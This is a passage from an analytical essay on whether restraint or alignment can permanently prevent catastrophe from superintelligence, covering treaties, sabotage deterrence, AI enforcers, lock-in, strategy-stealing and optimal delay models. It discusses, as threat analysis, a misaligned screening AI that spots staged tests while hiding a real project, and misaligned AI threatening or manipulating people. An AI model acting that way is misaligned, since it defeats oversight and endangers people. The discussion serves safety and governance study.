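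Hidden chips also wear out. One critic of Plan A believes that most of them fail after about five years, so a project that couldn't replace them would shrink. It could still become more dangerous if algorithms kept improving. Losing 90% of its chips over five years would set a project back by 27 months of algorithmic progress at the 8-month rate, but it would gain 60 months of progress in the same period. If the deal made progress ten times slower, the project would gain only 6 months' worth at the old rate, too little to make up for the lost chips. The annual risk from hidden projects would therefore probably rise if a government controlled chips without slowing research, but could fall for decades if it slowed research enough as well.

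### Secret research

Research is much harder to inspect than hardware. Carlsmith worries that a treaty on chips would leave governments still racing to improve algorithms. Each might prefer that all of them stopped, but if it couldn't check on the others, it would expect them to continue and would do the same in secret. He thinks this could happen even if every government believed that the work risked human extinction. Research still requires experiments that use chips, so a strict limit on chips would slow a secret race without ending it.

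One supporter of a halt argues that governments worried enough to dismantle their own chip factories would be too frightened to cheat. A critic replies that fear affects where governments set the limit, but that each would still gain power by having an AI slightly better than the limit allows. This reply is convincing about small violations but less so about superintelligence itself, because a government that believed superintelligence would kill its own people would have reason to stop before building it. However, small violations can add up, and a government might not know how close it was to superintelligence.

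The problem would be worst if both governments learned of a method that required so few resources that it could be used in secret. One participant in a discussion with the AI Futures Project noted that holding back would then take much more conviction than signing a treaty in which each side monitors the other.

Private groups may be easier to deter. In a discussion of MIRI's draft treaty, one participant expected that some of the few people with the necessary skills might join a criminal group. The participant thought that pressure from colleagues would discourage most of them, and that governments could intervene as they do against terrorist recruitment. A norm against such work can strengthen over time, particularly if students stop learning the forbidden skills. It could also weaken if a generation that had never seen a dangerous AI began to doubt the danger.

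### Walking away openly

Better inspection does little to stop a government from leaving a treaty openly. *Introducing Plan A* treats open withdrawal as the largest risk of a long delay, ahead of hidden projects. Its two examples of collapse, the New START and Iran agreements, both broke down in public. If the deal's annual risk of failure started at 6.3%, the rate implied by the Plan A team's forecast, and fell by 5% of its value each year, the deal would have a 28% chance of never failing. If the risk fell by 20% each year, the chance would be 73%.

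Wider support might help the political risk fall that quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that people who don't worry about misalignment might still want a halt because they fear mass unemployment, the misuse of powerful AI or an unstable balance between states. A treaty with several groups of supporters is less likely to collapse when one of them loses an election. Governments could also make leaving less attractive. Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher, criticises Plan A for letting the world build enormous numbers of chips that companies could quickly switch to dangerous research if the deal collapsed. With fewer chips, a government that left would need years to benefit, but hidden chips would make up a larger share of the total.

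Governments also have to act on what their inspectors find, and better monitoring equipment does not by itself make them more willing to do so. Plan A describes hypothetical failures in an appendix, and in most of them the equipment works but people ignore it. Regulators defer to the companies they supervise, officials approve a system because they want it to be safe, or a leader decides it is time to break the limit and dares the world to respond.

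### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of restraint that doesn't need a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of the most powerful AI, its rivals disable the project, first by hacking it and in extreme cases by bombing the data centres. Each state expects this, so none tries. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major AI powers are already in this situation, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

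If they are right, P4 has to hold even against a form of restraint that arises from rivalry itself. Carlsmith sees it as a serious advantage that nobody has to organise this restraint. But he thinks the arrangement looks dangerously unstable, partly because it works only while states can't defend their projects. AI is improving those defences, as in Project Glasswing, and a state could also move its chips underground.

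Sabotage is also suited to large targets. A rival can find and hit a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but it can't destroy an algorithm with bombs, and it may never find a small hidden site. As superintelligence becomes cheaper to build, more projects would be too small to hit. Each attack could also start a war between great powers, which Carlsmith considers a possible threat to humanity's whole future. The annual risk that deterrence by sabotage fails therefore seems more likely to rise than to fall.

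Carlsmith thinks it is better used to support an agreement. Governments could put approved data centres in places where the other side could destroy them if cooperation ended. Plan A includes a version of this, with each side's newest computers located within the other's reach. A government that broke the deal would then lose the chips that made breaking it worthwhile. Unlike inspection, this arrangement directly lowers the risk of open withdrawal, but it doesn't help against hidden projects.

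### Handing enforcement to AI

People get tired, retire and change their minds, which is the main reason to expect that the annual risk of failure can't be reduced below some minimum. Some writers have therefore considered giving AI part of the work of maintaining restraint.

Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) concerns technologies that would let small groups cause enormous destruction, such as a way for anyone to make a nuclear bomb from common materials. He argues that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will probably devastate civilisation unless the world leaves its *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, the police can't reliably prevent crimes, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few will do things almost everyone else would abhor. Superintelligence would be such a technology if it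 became cheap enough for a small group to build. Even a group with good motives could cause a disaster if it wrongly believed its system was safe.

Bostrom describes how governments might then prevent every attempt. Everybody would wear a "freedom tag", an ironically named collar with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived and alert human officers to anything suspicious. He offers this to illustrate what prevention might require in the worst case, and acknowledges that such a system could also support a permanent tyranny.

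The screening would not require a superintelligence. Existing AI can already transcribe speech and describe video, and AI at the level of a human expert could presumably tell forbidden research from a student's homework. Accuracy would still be a problem at this scale. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, officers would have to investigate 800,000 false alarms daily. Watching a few thousand data centres is a far smaller job, which is a strong reason to keep superintelligence expensive for as long as possible.

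People could test an AI screening system without completely trusting its motives, by staging fake violations and checking whether it reported them. But a misaligned system might recognise the tests, report every fake and ignore a real project that it favoured. Its alignment would therefore matter more as people relied on it more.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, went much further in 2012 when he proposed an "AI Nanny". It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a large force of robots, and it would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission. Its designers would make it strongly reluctant to change its goals or to increase its own intelligence quickly, and also reluctant to do anything that most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

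Goertzel wanted the Nanny to be only somewhat more intelligent than people, but he suggested this might put it as far above humans as humans are above apes. Such a system would be a superintelligence by Carlsmith's definition. Building it safely would require aligning it, so this version of the Nanny does not avoid C2, the conclusion that superintelligence must be aligned. The Nanny would also be limited to 200 years, after which someone would have to align its successor.

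Less capable AIs might be enough to enforce restraint, such as the expert-level AIs that would eventually take charge of Plan A's agreement. They could inspect data centres around the clock and respond to a violation in minutes. But they might lose to a hidden superintelligence, so they would have to catch every project before it built one. They would also have to be aligned, because an enforcer with control over the world's chips and weapons could take power without being superintelligent. Carlsmith likewise says that AI labour used for restraint in general has to be safe.

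The strongest challenge to P4 comes from "AGI and Lock-in" (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors understand the founders' goals differently. An institution staffed by AI could store exact copies of its founders' minds. Whenever its members disagreed about what a rule meant, they could start a fresh copy of a founding mind and ask it. Many copies could check one another for errors, and an already dominant institution could prevent rivals from arising.

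To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs an average annual failure risk of about one in ten million. Nobody has run a government that reliably, but repeated copying can preserve data that reliably. If each of four copies has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a year, and someone replaces any lost copy before the next year begins, the chance of losing all four in a given year is one in 100 million. Copying protects an institution in the same way only if its copies also fail independently, so it doesn't help against a flaw in goals that every copy shares.

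Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe what would be possible and don't predict that anyone will do it. They still undermine the best general argument for P4, which is that nothing people set up lasts forever. If they are right, an institution could enforce a ban on superintelligence for as long as it chose. Their argument depends on AGI that is roughly as capable as people and actually pursues the goals it was given. On their account, permanent restraint therefore still requires aligning AI, though a weaker and more familiar kind than superintelligence.

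All of this is compatible with the claim that humanity can't avoid aligning *some* powerful AI. The original argument has a stronger conclusion, that people must align a superintelligence. Trustworthy AI enforcers well below that level would be a counterexample to this stronger claim if they could last and could catch every project in time.

### The price of lasting restraint

The amount of surveillance that restraint requires depends mainly on how long restraint has to last. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules for chips to American rules for addictive medicines. Factories and buyers register with the government and accept inspections, and hardly anyone else notices. Alexander guesses that the chip industry, now regulated about as strictly as the average American industry, would become more strictly regulated than about 95% of them, and that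 chips would cost a few per cent more. He counts the ban on new open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as a real loss of freedom.

This is a persuasive defence of a ten-year deal, but not of a permanent one. If training a dangerous AI became as cheap as Alexander expects, governments would have to watch people as well as factories, and restraint might work only with something closer to Bostrom's collars.

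Carlsmith is most concerned that restraint could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve AI without owning any, just as America's aviation authority certifies aircraft without building them. Rival powers have no neutral body that both would trust with their secrets. He therefore expects pressure to merge all advanced development into a single project, or to let one country enforce the rules through military dominance. Either would give a few people control of both the most powerful AI and the means of keeping it from everyone else. A race could also end with one company or government in control, so this risk isn't only an argument against restraint.

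Plan A tries to spread power by requiring companies to publish their research. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander fears that a less idealistic government could adopt the plan's ban on open models but drop the requirement to publish. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and adding sunset clauses, under which their powers expire unless governments renew them.

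Safeguards against tyranny can make restraint easier to end. Suppose governments must renew a treaty every ten years and have a 90% chance of agreeing each time. That adds about one percentage point to the average annual risk of failure. Even if nothing else goes wrong, the treaty has only a 59% chance of lasting fifty years. Independent bodies that can block an abuse of power can also block an urgent response to a hidden project. The treaty's designers would have to decide how much additional risk of superintelligence to accept in return for a lower risk of tyranny.

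A regime that nobody can end will also preserve any mistake its founders made. They might overestimate the danger, or ban a kind of AI that later turns out to be safe and could have saved many lives. An institution of the kind that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could enforce that mistake for a million years, because the minds it consulted would be copies of the ones that made it. Goertzel's deadline would help protect against this, as would his requirement that the Nanny listen to people who think it has misunderstood its goals. Carlsmith would have regulators decide at each new level of AI whether developers had met a revisable standard for going further, rather than impose a single long halt. That would make errors easier to correct, but regulators could approve something dangerous each time they made such a decision.

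## Whether solving alignment would itself end the danger

Suppose a company builds a superintelligence and aligns it. The cost of building one keeps falling, and more actors become able to do it (P2). Some may be careless or malicious. If no restraint stops all of them forever (P4), one of them eventually builds a misaligned superintelligence, and the result is catastrophic (P5), even though somebody solved alignment years earlier.

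The argument therefore seems to prove too much. Its conclusion contrasts alignment with other uses of early AI, which only buy time, but its premises imply that aligning the first superintelligence also only buys time. C2 still states a necessary condition, but without this contrast, much of the reason for putting alignment research ahead of inspections and patches disappears.

A defender can reply that aligned superintelligence would change the situation in one of three ways. It might stop anyone from building a misaligned one, it might defeat any that somebody did build, or safe methods might become so cheap that nobody leaves them out. Prevention and defence are the same jobs that other plans give to early AI, and the argument denies that early AI can do them for long. P5 already leaves out defences run by aligned superintelligence, and P4 would need a similar exception for restraint.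 The argument then depends on a premise that its defenders rarely state:

- **P6.** Aligned superintelligence can make restraint or defence last, and no weaker AI can.

### Stricter standards than solving the problem

Carlsmith says that solving the alignment problem, as he defines it, is "very much not enough" to prevent a later loss of control. One actor could solve it while a rogue AI was already loose, or while more reckless actors held most of the power. That actor's methods might also be too slow to use in an ongoing race. He therefore distinguishes his definition from several stricter standards.

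| Standard | What it requires | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | Someone has built a superintelligence and can safely use its main abilities | Someone else builds a misaligned one, perhaps within months |
| Safety at all scales | Someone can also safely build up to the most powerful AI that is possible | Others don't use the safe methods, or get there first |
| Fully competitive safety | Someone can do this while keeping pace with extremely incautious rivals | A rival still builds a misaligned system and does great damage with it |
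| Permanent safety | The world stays secure from loss of control for good | People use aligned AI to do terrible things |

A defender of the argument can say that alignment ends the danger only if it brings permanent safety, or something close to it. Carlsmith aims instead to give the people who come next safe, superintelligent help, which they could use to design the next generation of AI, deal with incautious actors and improve governance. He thinks that seeking permanent safety means trying to control the future too tightly, and that people today can't solve the whole future in advance.

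This is a reasonable aim, but it weakens the contrast with early AI. Carlsmith allows that the help might fail, with the first aligned superintelligences reporting that they can't find a safe way to build anything stronger. People would then need restraint again, at a higher level of capability, for as long as the problem stayed unsolved. Early AI, which he also regards as a source of hope, could provide some of the same help.

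### If safe methods cost almost nothing

The extra time and money needed to make an AI safe is often called the *alignment tax*. If the tax were close to zero, hardly anyone would have a reason to avoid it, because a misaligned superintelligence would endanger its builder along with everyone else. Carlsmith thinks it is enough for safety to be *adequately competitive*, meaning the tax is low enough, given the actual competition, to prevent any loss of control. Governments and companies could help by sharing safe methods and evidence of the danger.

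The catch-up formula shows roughly what "low enough" means. Suppose that the computation needed for a given capability halves every 8 months. If safety multiplies the computation needed for training by ten, a project that leaves it out can build the same system about 27 months before a careful project with the same budget. If safety adds only 10%, the lead is about five weeks. Few governments would risk extinction for a five-week lead, but some might for a lead of two years. Safety can also add to the computation needed to run the system. An aligned AI that ran a thousand times more slowly than a misaligned one might lose every contest in which speed mattered, even if training it took little computation.

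Cheap alignment methods help most with builders who would otherwise have been careless, and less with honest mistakes. If each new superintelligence had a one in 1,000 chance of turning out misaligned despite its builders' best efforts, and people built 5,000 of them independently, the chance that all were aligned would be below 1%. This calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but builders would presumably learn from any failures they survived.

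Alignment methods that take few resources may also do nothing about malice. Carlsmith considers a doomsday cult that builds an AI to destroy the world. That AI would count as aligned, like the dictator's obedient general, and better alignment methods would make it serve the cult more reliably. Some actors might also want the most powerful AI possible and not care what it was aligned to. Carlsmith suggests that such recklessness may be hard to pass on to the AI itself, because an AI with its own aims has reason to be careful about what its successor will want.

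A low alignment tax would remove much, but not all, of the danger. Anyone still willing to build unaligned superintelligence would have to be stopped or beaten.

### Whether aligned AI could hold its own

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examines what happens if some misaligned AI exists alongside a larger amount of aligned AI. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. The people could be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI. People would get 99% of the influence over the long-term future, on average.

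This reasoning, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, depends on what he calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much influence. That influence has to be flexible, because people don't yet know what they want in the long run and need to be able to decide later how to use it. If the misaligned AI makes money by trading, for example, an aligned AI can make the same trades and give its users the profits.

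The assumption explains why Christiano wants aligned AI to be *competitive*. If people can build powerful AI but can't align it, they have no way to copy what a misaligned AI does for itself. He therefore asks alignment researchers only to ensure that people who use aligned AI are at no disadvantage against a misaligned AI with the same resources, not to guarantee a good future.

Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true. He thinks it is a good enough approximation to serve as a default, and lists eleven ways in which it could fail, beginning with a failure of alignment itself. Several of the others matter here:

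- People are fragile. A misaligned AI could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't make the same threat against it. It could also manipulate the people whose wishes an aligned AI serves.
- A minority can make threats that a majority can't copy. An AI with 1% of the resources might threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half.
- An AI that doesn't mind destroying the world can take risks that others won't. Christiano considers this less important, because causing extinction on purpose seems much easier than causing it by accident.
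- People want things other than influence. If they invest a tenth of their resources in the future while the AI invests everything, an AI that starts with 1% will end up with about 9%.
- AIs with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to reach agreements with one another than people do.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai adds that being aligned can itself put an AI at a disadvantage. An AI that accepts correction from its users must go along with some of their mistakes, or wait while they make up their minds. A misaligned AI doesn't have to do either, and it can exploit the users' mistakes.

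Even if the assumption holds, keeping 99% of the future on average could mean losing a hundredth of it to the misaligned AI, which most people could accept, or facing a one in a hundred chance that the AI takes everything. Symmetry doesn't show which of these would happen. In the second case, the danger would never quite end, because each new misaligned AI would bring a new risk of catastrophe.

The assumption also concerns competition for influence, and copying an attacker's strategy does not protect against one who only wants to destroy. A reader's comment on *Six thoughts on AI safety*, an essay that discusses how humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, raises this point. Aligned AIs would need to develop a defence against every technology that could destroy civilisation, each in time to stop it. Nothing guarantees that such defences exist.

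Christiano observes that a large majority needn't rely on copying, because it can stop a minority from doing something dangerous. Wei Dai says that if strategy-stealing fails, one group could gain enough of an advantage to take over the world and prevent anyone from building misaligned AI, or the world's governments could coordinate to prevent it. Both are forms of restraint, so anyone defending P6 has to explain why aligned superintelligence would be better at them than early AI.

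### Why superintelligence might succeed where early AI fails

The best case for P6 begins with how capable each AI would be relative to its rivals. Early AI has to keep everyone from building something far more capable than itself, and it might lose to the first project it missed. An aligned superintelligence would mostly face newcomers no stronger than itself, and often weaker.

It could also work much faster than people. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines that whoever builds one such mind could then run a million copies, each a thousand times faster. An aligned superintelligence running at that speed could do a thousand years of thinking in one year. It might use the time to design better inspection equipment or find a safe way to build its successor before most rivals had finished their first attempt.

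Resources also matter. If aligned systems already ran most of the world's factories, laboratories and data centres, a misaligned newcomer would start with very little. Aligned systems would then hold a share of resources like the 99% in Christiano's example, and they could defend against misaligned systems that people had failed to avoid building.

This combination is the strongest point in favour of P6. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that someone evades restraint and builds a misaligned superintelligence. If early AI always loses to it, the chance of surviving fifty years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If aligned superintelligences defeat 99% of these misaligned ones, the annual risk falls to 0.05%, and the chance of surviving fifty years rises to about 98%. Over a thousand years, the chance falls to about 61%, so the safety would not be permanent unless aligned superintelligence could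 keep lowering the risk.

A single superintelligence might also become so dominant that no rival could start. Steve Byrnes makes this point in reply to Nielsen, arguing that if the world is heading for one dominant superintelligence, the goal is to align it. Prevention would be most reliable in that case, but people would have given one system, or the organisation that controlled it, more power than any government has ever had.

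### If capability rises gradually

Capability may rise gradually, without the sharp divide in P6 between superintelligence and everything below it. Suppose each new AI is only slightly better than the last, and everyone agrees on which one is the first superintelligence. If that system could keep others from building misaligned superintelligence, the one before it could probably do nearly as well. P6 would then be false as stated, and it would be more useful to ask how much capability each job requires.

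A defender could answer that a small advantage sometimes decides a contest, so an AI's ability to enforce restraint might rise sharply even if its capability doesn't. That's possible, but what matters is its advantage over whatever rivals can build, not whether it meets the definition of superintelligence. If governments stopped development at the level of the best human experts, aligned AI at that level would be as strong as anything the rules allowed. The danger would be a hidden project that went further. The first aligned superintelligence would face the same danger, because it would only just qualify as a superintelligence, and somebody might secretly build a far stronger one.

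The worry goes away only when AI is near the limit of possible capability, because nobody can then build anything much stronger. P6 is therefore most plausible for aligned AI near that limit, and much less plausible for the first aligned superintelligence, the subject of current plans. Carlsmith's "safety at all scales" describes the ability to reach that limit safely. Even at the limit, a weaker AI might cause a catastrophe if some weapon were impossible to defend against.

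A gradual rise would also shrink the lead. The ten best models that Ho and colleagues compared were only months apart. If the race is that close when the first aligned superintelligence appears, its owners will probably be unable to stop everyone else and will need an agreement with the rivals just behind them. They could use superintelligent help to negotiate it, but it would still be a treaty between governments, with the usual problems. But a misaligned newcomer would also lack a large lead, which would make it easier to defend against.

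A sudden jump in capability would make P6 more plausible, since whoever made the jump could outclass everyone else. But researchers would also have less experience with systems nearly as capable as the first superintelligence before they had to align it. A plan to end the danger through a decisive lead therefore depends on the conditions in which that superintelligence would be hardest to align.

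The two kinds of restraint differ in one way that doesn't depend on a jump. A ban on superintelligence requires everyone to give up its benefits. Once someone has learned to align superintelligence and shared the method, governments could let everyone build it and forbid only unsafe versions. A country would then gain much less by cheating, because it could get nearly everything it wanted legally, so fewer actors would want to cheat (P3). This weaker incentive to cheat is a better reason to expect alignment to help restraint last than the greater power of the AI enforcing it.

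A rule that allowed only aligned superintelligence would be much harder to enforce than a ban. Under a ban, inspectors look for large training runs that shouldn't exist. Under the more permissive rule, they would have to examine many legal projects and tell an aligned superintelligence from one that only appeared aligned, and they would probably need help from aligned AI to do it. The permissive rule's advantage over a ban also depends on a low alignment tax, and it has little effect on people who want to cause destruction.

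### Dangerous knowledge from aligned AI

Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever uses it, and that the usual discussion focuses too much on whether people will lose control of AI. Science might lead to what he calls a *recipe for ruin*, a technology that is cheap, easy to make and capable of killing nearly everyone. It wouldn't matter much whether a rogue AI or a person used it.

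Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. An aligned AI would presumably refuse if its developers had wanted it to, but other developers would make different choices. Armed forces wouldn't accept an AI that kept militarily useful facts from them, and some idealists object to any limit on the search for truth. The methods used to make an AI polite and safe can also make one obey people with much worse intentions. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who needed only a few hundred dollars of further training to make an openly available model far more helpful with pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

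Nielsen also concludes that unrestricted systems will always be easier to build than aligned ones. Understanding reality as deeply as possible is a clear goal, and researchers can test whether a system is getting better at it. Alignment requires agreement about what an AI should refuse to do, and people disagree about that and change their minds. He may overstate the difference, because an AI has to follow its users' intentions to be useful to them, even as a weapon, so most builders want some kind of alignment. His point holds better for restrictions that protect everyone else.

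The second part of his objection would apply even if nobody removed the restrictions. Deep knowledge can be used for both good and harm. Quantum mechanics led to much of modern medicine and electronics but also to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have had the benefits without learning what made the weapons possible. A superintelligence that sincerely tried to cure diseases might discover how to cause terrible ones.

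An aligned superintelligence could also recognise the danger and stop, as people sometimes have. Scientists working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, realised that immune systems might fail to recognise them, and many of those scientists publicly gave up the work in 2024. Nielsen cites this as an example of a possible recipe for ruin, but it also shows that researchers can foresee some dangers. The superintelligence ought to be better at this than they were, provided that its owners let it decline to continue. Nielsen worries most about owners who wouldn't allow that.

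He compares safe AI to safe matches, which are only one part of fire safety, along with buildings, alarms and fire brigades. He cites an estimate that in 2014 the United States spent $273 billion on protection against fire and still lost $55 billion to it. He argues that a superintelligence is likewise safe only in a world that can cope with what it makes possible.

Nielsen goes further and claims that alignment research can make matters worse. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method Christiano helped develop, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become a very successful product, and that success helped start the race towards superintelligence. Nielsen therefore thinks that companies will pay for this sort of safety without encouragement, and that people who want to reduce the danger should usually work on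 governance, defence or slowing AI down.

The history is suggestive, but it is one case, and companies might have found another way to make chatbots presentable a year or two later. Work on detecting whether an AI is deceiving its developers probably does less for sales than work on making it pleasant. Nielsen accepts that safe superintelligence requires aligned superintelligence, so he objects to the advice people often draw from C2 rather than to C2 itself. He recommends much the same work that proponents of the argument dismiss as buying time, and admits that he can't see a complete path to safety that way either.

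### Coordination after alignment

Christiano had accepted much of this nine years earlier. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), he grants that solving AI control, his term then for roughly what is now called alignment, is just "delaying the inevitable" as far as global coordination is concerned, though he still thinks it is very valuable. In a talk on the state of the field, he goes less far and treats alignment as one part of a larger project of making AI go well.

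Christiano answers an objection that poses a dilemma. If the world becomes able to stop people from using destructive technologies before anyone builds dangerous AI, nobody will build it, and the world can do without alignment. If the world never becomes able to do that, some later technology will destroy it even if researchers solve alignment. Christiano replies that the world might learn to coordinate after AI arrives but before the next technology that could destroy it, in which case its survival would depend on alignment.

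He gave a simple model. Let *a* be the probability that the world coordinates well enough before it faces AI that would be catastrophic without alignment, and *b* the probability that it does so before the next comparable danger. Solving alignment then raises the chance of survival from *a* to *b*, or from *a* to 1 if there are no later dangers. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.6, for example, alignment adds 0.4, compared with 0.8 without later dangers. Christiano argued that later dangers reduce the value of alignment by no more than half. This requires at least an even chance that a world that had failed to coordinate before AI would do so in time afterwards. His critic thought an even chance was far too high, because Christiano had argued only that AI might help coordination as much as it helped people develop destructive technology.

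The same model can be used to compare different uses of early AI. If researchers have a 50% chance of solving alignment in time, the chance of survival is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.4. If using early AI for alignment research raised their chance to 75%, survival would rise to 0.5. If using it for treaties and inspection instead raised *a* from 0.2 to 0.4 and left everything else unchanged, survival would also rise to 0.5. These numbers are invented, and better coordination early on would probably raise *b* as well. But in this model alignment research is not the only use of early AI that matters, and its advantage over other uses depends on how much early AI could improve each probability.

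As an example of coordination, Christiano imagined a single agency with sole access to all technology invented since 1950. It could prevent anyone else from building powerful AI by guarding the factories that make computers and watching for large groups of criminals trying to build their own. He didn't recommend this, and several readers called it a nightmare. When one of them said that such control would be impossible without AI doing very intrusive work, he replied that cheap human-level AI would be enough to watch everyone alive, and that much simpler AI could probably do most of the watching. He also doubted that the agency could remain stable without considerable progress on AI control. This agrees with the earlier point that AI enforcers would have to be aligned but not superintelligent, and it counts against P6.

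## What bought time is worth

If the argument is right, early AI can only buy time unless it helps to align a superintelligence, so it seems that early AI should work on alignment before anything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents this reasoning as an objection to its own view. According to the objection, people need to prepare only for alignment, because a catastrophically misaligned superintelligence would make all other preparation irrelevant, and an aligned one could solve the remaining problems.

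But other preparations also affect whether alignment succeeds. Suppose alignment needs ten years of research at the present speed, and a race leaves only two. Doubling the speed of research would not be enough, but doubling it and adding three years would. A treaty that only adds time could therefore determine whether alignment succeeds. The value of the extra time depends on how much the risk of misalignment falls during it.

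### When a year of delay pays

Delay does harm even if restraint works perfectly. People die while waiting for medicines that a safe superintelligence might have invented, and civilisation remains exposed to dangers other than AI. Carlsmith roughly estimates both risks. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the average person's annual risk of death is 0.75%. For civilisation, he assumes an existential risk from these other dangers of 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Even if a safe superintelligence would remove both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The low end applies to someone who cares about the survival of civilisation, and the high end to someone who cares only about the people now alive.

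Carlsmith thinks a delay could easily meet this standard for some years, though maybe not for decades. Suppose the risk of misalignment is 20% and research cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. The first year removes 2 percentage points, which is twenty times the reduction needed to make the delay worthwhile for civilisation. Once the risk has fallen to 1%, another year removes only 0.1 points, and waiting is no longer clearly worthwhile.

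He therefore disagrees with advocates who want a halt to last until there is a formal proof of safety or an overwhelming consensus. If the remaining risk is 1% and research removes a twentieth of it each year, civilisation loses about twice as much by waiting as it gains.

The threshold can also change during a delay. If AI makes biological weapons easier to build, each year of waiting becomes more dangerous, while AI tools that prevent pandemics would make it less dangerous. A safe superintelligence might leave some of the other dangers unsolved for years. If it removed only half of them, a delay would need to achieve only half as much to be worthwhile.

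### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, generally favours shorter delays because he considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The operation may kill the patient, but so will the disease. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

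Bostrom's simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. The average person has about 40 years left to live. He supposes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years with a launch and 40 without one. Launching gives them longer lives on average if *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

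The 97% figure doesn't mean that people should launch at that level of risk, since they might do better by waiting. Bostrom's next model therefore asks when to launch. Let *p*₀ be the present risk of catastrophe and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. The annual death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before the launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the launch happens after *t* years, people can expect to live for another

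*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. The best time to launch is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or immediately, if this is negative. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% of its value each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If it falls by 50% a year, the wait is 3.9 years, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, since waiting gains them so little. Long waits make sense in this model only when the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

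Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is significantly too high. Using Carlsmith's rate of 0.75% instead lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to about 20. But a constant rate of 0.75% would give the average person another 133 years of life. People's risk of death rises as they age, so Carlsmith's rate suits a delay of a few years, but a delay of several decades needs a rate closer to Bostrom's.

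Bostrom also considers what happens if safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system under confinement and use it to help with the research. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50%, falling by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, before progress slows again. The best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years, exactly as long as the two fast periods together, so its length comes almost directly from a guess about how long research would stay fast.

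A year of delay is worth most when researchers can learn most from it, which is probably when they have a system close to the dangerous one. Bostrom advises developing AGI quickly and then being ready to pause before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many of his scenarios, people now alive would benefit from reaching AGI sooner. His advice assumes that developers will be able to stop at the right moment, but a race that brings AGI sooner may also make stopping harder.

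He stresses that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. A badly designed pause could move research into secret or military projects, and one that came too early could make people less willing to pause later.

### Counting future generations

These results depend heavily on counting only existing people. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the fraction of humanity that dies. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of one person in ten, even though the second would leave billions of people alive to have descendants.

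One critic, in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argued that people now alive do care what happens after them, since almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations, and that working out what a moral view implies is useful even if the view is incomplete. Elsewhere in the discussion, he describes concern for existing people as one possible component of a more plausible view. Some existing people also reject his conclusion on their own behalf. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, writes that he fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65 and that he finds the paper's support for faster development abhorrent.

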